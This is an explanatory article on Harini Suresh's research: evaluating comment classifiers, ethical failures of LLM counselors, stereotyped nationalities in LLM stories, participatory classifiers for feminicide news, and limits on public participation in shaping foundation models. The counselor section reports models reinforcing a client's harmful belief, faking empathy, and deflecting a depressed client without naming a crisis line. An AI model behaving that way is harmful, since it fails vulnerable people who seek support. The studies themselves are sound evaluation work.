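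A moderator was delighted with a program that caught not quite two-thirds of the comments accusing people of making up their stories, because human moderators caught fewer. A standard benchmark cannot reflect that comparison.

The method's results depend heavily on the data and the user. One participant couldn't build a set of positive discussions about LGBT people from a humor subreddit because the search kept leading to hostile comments. Participants often added whole clusters after skimming them, so a test's percentage partly reflects which comments they included. Suresh and colleagues didn't measure whether writing tests led people to trust the programs more appropriately, which is what readers of the 2020 experiment would most want to know.

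### Language models as counselors

A comment filter has one output to check, but a language model acting as a counselor can go wrong in many ways over a long conversation. For *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025), Iftikhar, Xiao and three colleagues, including Suresh as last author, asked people with relevant training to look for such failures.

For 18 months, seven trained peer counselors wrote instructions telling language models to follow cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people re-examine harmful thoughts. They tested the models on themselves in 110 sessions and discussed the results weekly. Separately, three licensed psychologists reviewed 27 simulated sessions, in which a model replied to clients' messages from real, published conversations.

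The team identified 15 ethical violations in these sessions and grouped them under five headings: ignoring the client's circumstances, collaborating poorly, faking empathy, discriminating unfairly and handling danger badly. In one simulated session, a client felt that her father wished she had never been born, and the model reinforced the belief instead of questioning it. In another, a client described feeling lonely and depressed, and the model responded that it couldn't help and suggested talking to a professional or someone they trusted, without naming a crisis line.

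Brown University's *New study* (2025) announced that chatbots "systematically violate" ethics standards. The problems recurred across models and instructions, but the study was designed to find kinds of failure, so its results don't show how common they are. It had no human counselors for comparison, and the clients in the simulated sessions had been replying to a person. The models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3, are also long out of date. Some of the listed violations also depend on a contested judgment. The team counts "I understand" as deception when a model writes it, on the grounds that a model has no self that could understand, though the same words would be good practice from a human counselor.

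Newer evidence suggests the problem persists. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) tests seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, in Chinese mental health scenarios. In scenarios about staying within one's competence and referring people elsewhere, the models broke the rules in their first reply 15% of the time. When the first reply was acceptable, they broke them later in the conversation 55% of the time. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed most of these failures. Each scenario targets a particular ethical area, so the rates may not apply to ordinary conversations.

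### Language models as storytellers

Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, looked for a harm that can't be seen in any single answer. They define the Global Majority as the 135 members of the Group of 77, a UN bloc of mostly developing countries. They started with 500,000 very short stories that five older models had written for an earlier study, from prompts about Americans at school, at work and in love. Only 9,710 stories, about 2%, included a character from another country.

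Some prompts gave one character power over another, such as a doctor treating a patient. In these stories, characters with minoritized national identities were over 50 times more likely to have the subordinate role than the dominant one. The wording of the prompts probably explains part of this ratio. A prompt that asks for "an American doctor" who treats a patient already makes the powerful character American, which leaves mainly the subordinate role for foreigners.

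The team partly addressed this by generating another 292,500 stories with one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, using prompts that put people from each of 195 countries in the powerful role. The bias towards the United States persisted, so the models weren't just repeating the word "American". But only 172 of the new stories included a character from a country other than the one in the prompt, which is less than one per country on average and too few to support conclusions about most nationalities.

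Both sets of stories came from models by American developers, and the prompts were in English. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected over 650,000 stories from 23 models in 10 languages and found that harmful stereotypes change with the language of the prompt, often targeting groups that matter locally. They also report that recent models score close to the maximum on the well-known bias tests, which mostly ask a model to recognize a stereotype or complete a preset sentence.

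A model can also have the facts about a culture and still portray it badly. For *TALES* (2025), people from Indian communities marked over 2,900 misrepresentations in 540 stories about Indian identities, or more than five per story. In most cases, the models seemed to have the relevant facts but failed to use them in the stories, so a quiz about Indian culture would not have exposed the problem.

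## How much say can affected people have over general-purpose AI?

The moderators, psychologists and readers in those studies judged models that others had built. Suresh has also involved affected people from the start in projects on small models designed for a single task. Those projects show that participation takes a lot of work even under favorable conditions.

### Tracking feminicide

Feminicide is the gender-related killing of women and girls. Official records are often incomplete, so activists compile their own, known as counterdata, and find many of their cases in the news. Their searches also return many reports of other violent crimes, which are slow and distressing to read. Suresh, Movva and colleagues worked with activists on software to do some of this sorting, and described the work in *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (2022). Suresh also describes the project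 in detail in her doctoral thesis.

The work was part of Data Against Feminicide, which D'Ignazio's lab runs with the activist group Feminicidio Uruguay and the Latin American Initiative for Open Data. Activists and researchers decided together to build a daily email of relevant news stories. A program collects articles that match a group's search terms, a classifier estimates the probability that each one is relevant, and the email normally lists those with a probability above 0.75. The team built the first training sets with Women Count USA (399 articles in English) and Feminicidio Uruguay (424 in Spanish). On articles held back from training, the English classifier was right 84.8% of the time and the Spanish one 81.6%.

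Seven groups tried the system for eight weeks in 2021 and rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the tools had made the week's work easier or less taxing (Dogan, 2022, *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection*). Groups that tracked all feminicides in a region gave an average of 3.86. The three that tracked killings of Black or Indigenous women gave between 2.55 and 2.83, and some of them spent more time than before because so many alerts were irrelevant.

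Both groups that helped build the training sets tracked feminicides in general, so the tool worked best for groups like the ones that designed it. Dogan, who worked on the project, concludes that participatory methods cannot fully prevent such failures.

The team then built separate models for two of the dissatisfied groups. The Sovereign Bodies Institute tracks missing and murdered Indigenous women, girls and two-spirit people ("two-spirit" is an Indigenous term for some gender identities other than man or woman). The African American Policy Forum tracks police violence against Black women. The team relied on intersectionality, the idea that forms of oppression such as racism and sexism combine to produce distinct problems. It therefore stopped using one definition of feminicide for everyone, and each group decided what counted as relevant.

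They first added articles from each group's own database as positive examples. The Forum's new model still returned many stories about police killing Black men, probably because it had learned to recognize police violence and nothing more specific. The team therefore collected near misses like these as negative examples. They also gave each article two labels, one for police violence and one for feminicide, and tried three ways of finding articles with both. The simplest was a single classifier for the combination. Another trained two classifiers on all the articles and multiplied their probabilities. The third trained the feminicide classifier only on articles about police violence, which follows the rule

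$$P(\text{police and feminicide}) = P(\text{police}) \times P(\text{feminicide} \mid \text{police})$$

This may help because many feminicides are killings by a partner. A classifier trained on all of them could learn to rely on words about husbands, which don't help much in recognizing a police shooting. The Institute's model worked the same way, but with a label for Indigenous news instead of one for police violence.

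| Method | Policy Forum (AUC) | Sovereign Bodies Institute (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 0.913 | 0.941 |
| Two classifiers, both trained on all articles | 0.931 | 0.954 |
| Two classifiers, one trained only on related articles | 0.944 | 0.959 |

These scores come from collections in which about a third of the articles were relevant, but the share in the daily news is far smaller. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of relevant articles and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In a collection like the Forum's, about 90% of the articles it flagged would be relevant. If only 1% of incoming articles were relevant, that figure would fall to about 15%. The team planned for this problem by monitoring the models on live news and then asking the groups to try them. *News as Data for Activists*, by Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, reports that in early use the specialized models returned a much higher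 share of relevant articles than the general one.

The team didn't label the victims' race, because it was hard to infer from most articles, so they couldn't measure how well the Forum's model found cases involving Black women specifically. Some Black and Indigenous news outlets also publish only on Facebook or as PDFs, which the system couldn't read. Even so, Bhargava and colleagues counted 26 groups using the alerts, and an activist at Women Count USA reported finding 38 cases in one week from sources she had never seen.

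### Agreeing on what to label

*Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026), with Suresh as last author, describes a follow-up project in which researchers and activists considered whether AI could help journalists report on feminicide more responsibly. They needed labeled examples of good and bad reporting. Companies usually hire anonymous workers to label data under fixed instructions, but this project held workshops where activists, journalists and researchers could change the categories as well as apply them. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part.

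The team began with one list of categories for everyone, which soon caused problems. Their English example of sensational language, "passionate outburst", became *crimen pasional* in Spanish, a phrase long used to excuse killers. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a crime. After the first workshop, the team held separate ones in Spanish and English.

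The 31 people in the Spanish workshop came mostly from Latin America and agreed on a working list. The 14 in the English workshop came from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya and found agreement much harder. Gao and colleagues call the agreement they sought "tactical consensus", in which people negotiate categories that are good enough for a particular purpose and place, without treating them as the only correct ones.

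The process was slow. Participants in the follow-up workshops earned $60, or $100 for leading a discussion, and 28 people went on to label articles for a further $40 to $190. They labeled an average of 15.5 articles each, for a total of about 430 sets of labels. Some payments arrived late because the universities weren't set up to pay people around the world. Participants also questioned the project's purpose. Some feared that AI would make stories all sound alike, and one hoped that designing a tool would teach people enough to make the tool unnecessary.

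Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the participants' shared feminist commitments made agreement easier. The 14 participants, all interested in one subject, still found it difficult to agree, which suggests that it will be hard to find rules that suit everybody who uses a general-purpose model.

### The participatory ceiling

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data so that they or others can adapt it to many tasks. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, reviewed how developers and researchers had involved outsiders in shaping such models. They used a scale from Delgado and colleagues (2023) with four modes of participation:

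- **Consultation:** developers ask people what they prefer.
- **Inclusion:** people discuss particular design choices.
- **Collaboration:** people help create the options.
- **Ownership:** people shape the whole design process.

A project can fall at different points on this scale for its goal, who takes part, how they take part, and what their input can change.

| Practice | Who takes part | What they do | Rating |
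|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Mostly crowd workers and contractors | Choose the better of two answers | Consultation throughout |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 US adults | Propose and vote on principles | Inclusion for its goal and participants, consultation for the rest |
| Red teaming | Recruited experts | Try to make the model fail | Up to inclusion, but consultation for what it can change |

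In Collective Constitutional AI, the AI company Anthropic polled a representative sample of Americans on how a model should behave. It turned the principles with wide agreement into a "constitution" and trained a model to follow it. It left out more divisive principles, such as those about whether to put individual or collective good first. This method favors principles that most people already accept. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have about 20 members in the sample, so a principle that mattered only to them would be left out unless many others supported it. Participants also had no say over the model's other training data, its uses, or whether Anthropic should release it.

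Suresh and colleagues argue that these efforts run into a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected communities can shape a model meant for nearly everyone. They give two reasons. The first is corporate control. The companies that own most of these models answer to shareholders, often deny liability for what customers do with their products, and risk public criticism if they bring in advocacy groups. The second is universality. People know most about their own circumstances, but shaping a universal model requires them to judge abstract principles. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her classroom, but much less about whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions".

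### Foundation, subfloor and surface

Their proposal adds two layers above the foundation model, and they illustrate it with software that transcribes and summarizes conversations between doctors and patients. The software has to work for many accents and dialects, be medically accurate, and let patients refuse to be recorded. The developer of a general model knows too little about any one clinic to meet all these requirements, and a single clinic may have too few recordings of some dialects to test the software properly.

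The middle layer, or "subfloor", serves a whole field such as health care. Patient organizations could pool recordings from their communities. A group in a mostly Black area might contribute recordings of African American Language and ask Black midwives which errors would endanger mothers, while a group serving Asian American immigrants might raise concerns about mental health care. Together they could adapt a shared speech model and audit it for the risks each group had identified. They might, for example, forbid the model from repeating known biases in assessing pain, the same problem that came to Suresh's attention at her lab meeting.

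The "surface" is a particular use, such as transcription at one hospital. Patients and staff there would first decide whether they wanted the software at all. If they did, they could build on the shared model and audits, and add tests for the hospital's patients.

A subfloor could also put pressure on the foundation layer. In another of the paper's examples, publishers and writers license their work to AI developers collectively, perhaps through the NewsGuild, a media workers' union, because writers have too little leverage individually. All these cases are hypothetical, although Suresh and colleagues consulted a specialist in each field.

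The feminicide alerts work somewhat like a subfloor, though they weren't designed as one. Many groups share the same servers and news sources, and some have their own models on top. Such a layer can also fail. Media Cloud, one of the outside services that supply the news stories, had long outages in late 2021 and early 2022, and the alerts delivered nothing for more than three months. Activists could help design the classifiers, but they depended on a service they didn't control.

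### How firm is the ceiling?

The argument from corporate control rests on present incentives, which governments could change by making developers liable for harm or requiring them to share decisions. The argument from universality is harder to answer because it would also apply to a model built by a government or a nonprofit. Part of it, however, is that developers ask abstract questions, which they could make specific. A developer could ask teachers about tutoring and nurses about hospital notes, then train the model on thousands of such answers. The developer would still decide how to weigh the answers, so people would give better advice but have no more power than before.

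There is also a good case for asking the public at large. Some choices affect every field, such as whether a model should help someone break into a computer, and a hospital may not be able to reverse them once they are built in. Many people also use a general chatbot directly rather than through a hospital or newsroom, and someone who turns to one for counseling at home has no obvious surface layer to take part in. A representative poll also reaches people who don't belong to any organization, who would have little say in a subfloor run by advocacy groups. Suresh and colleagues want developers to deepen this kind of public input, but argue that it isn't enough by itself.

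They also raise three problems with their own proposal. Spreading decisions over several layers makes it less clear who is responsible when, for example, a chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves. Powerful companies could use a subfloor to look democratic while keeping control, and a subfloor covering something as broad as the English language might become as centralized as the model beneath it. Participation also takes time from people who may have little to spare. The Indigenous activists in the 2021 pilot had already faced this problem when a tool meant to reduce their work added to it.

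### A language model for newsrooms

Tseng, Young and colleagues (2025), with Suresh again as last author, applied the idea to journalism in *Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk*, exploring with people in the industry what a language model of their own might look like. The team interviewed journalists, editors and technologists, according to a Fordham University profile of Aimee Rinehart, one of the researchers. They drew up a plan for a "Newsroom Tooling Alliance", in which ownership means that newsrooms govern the model, obtain its data ethically and fit it to their own work.

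In Tech Policy Press' *Could an Alliance of News Organizations Build an LLM for Journalism*, respondents supported some cooperation against control by technology companies, but large and small organizations had different incentives. One respondent complained that The New York Times can make a deal with OpenAI while the company simply takes his work, because "I have no bargaining power". A newspaper that can sell its archive on its own has less reason to pool it with others, yet an alliance without the big archives would have less to bargain with. This is a serious difficulty for the collective licensing in the 2024 paper.

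Interviews about a proposed model also can't show whether newsrooms would pay for it or keep it running. Suresh, Tseng, Rinehart and their co-author Marianne Aubin Le Quéré were still pursuing the idea in April 2026, when they organized a workshop at Brown on collective governance of AI in newsrooms. The Data Science Institute (2026) describes their concern that journalism increasingly depends on a few large technology companies. Other researchers are also focusing on a single field. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (2026) offers a framework for participatory AI governance in journalism, and *Editorial Alignment* (2026) draws on editors' expertise.

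### Governance and safety

Suresh and eight others organized a workshop on AI governance for the April 2025 CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. In the workshop plan, *Sociotechnical AI Governance*, Feng, Pang and colleagues consider technical research on governing data, models and computing power valuable but "by no means sufficient on its own", because laws, workplaces and power relations also determine how AI affects people.

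The workshop's organizers posed four challenges: anticipating which risks matter most, identifying where to focus governance and who should lead it, designing measures that work in practice, and evaluating whether they have worked. The event's website, STAIG@CHI'25, called it the first CHI workshop on the subject. The organizers expected about 45 people and planned to publish a shared collection of goals, research questions and resources afterwards.

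The plan covers the most advanced AI systems, and its account of governance includes the EU's AI Act and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to what its models can do. Suresh's DISCO Lab similarly wants testing to cover social, political and organizational conditions as well as a model's behavior.

Suresh spoke about safety more directly in her 2023 interview with Brown CS News. The interviewer mentioned apocalyptic coverage of AI and asked whether it was daunting for such a new field to have to worry about its potential for harm already. Suresh didn't think so. She said that people have long audited airplanes and medical devices, and that despite important differences, those fields "have a lot to teach us". The layers she and her co-authors proposed the following year would make foundation models easier to audit, because auditors would have a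 particular field and use to examine.

Her answer was about methods, and she didn't say how likely she thought a catastrophe was. In the 2024 paper, she and her co-authors write that hype about artificial general intelligence pushes the public to speculate about risks far from their own lives. They would rather ask about harms people already face. This is advice on how to consult the public, and people could accept it even if they disagree completely about catastrophic risk.
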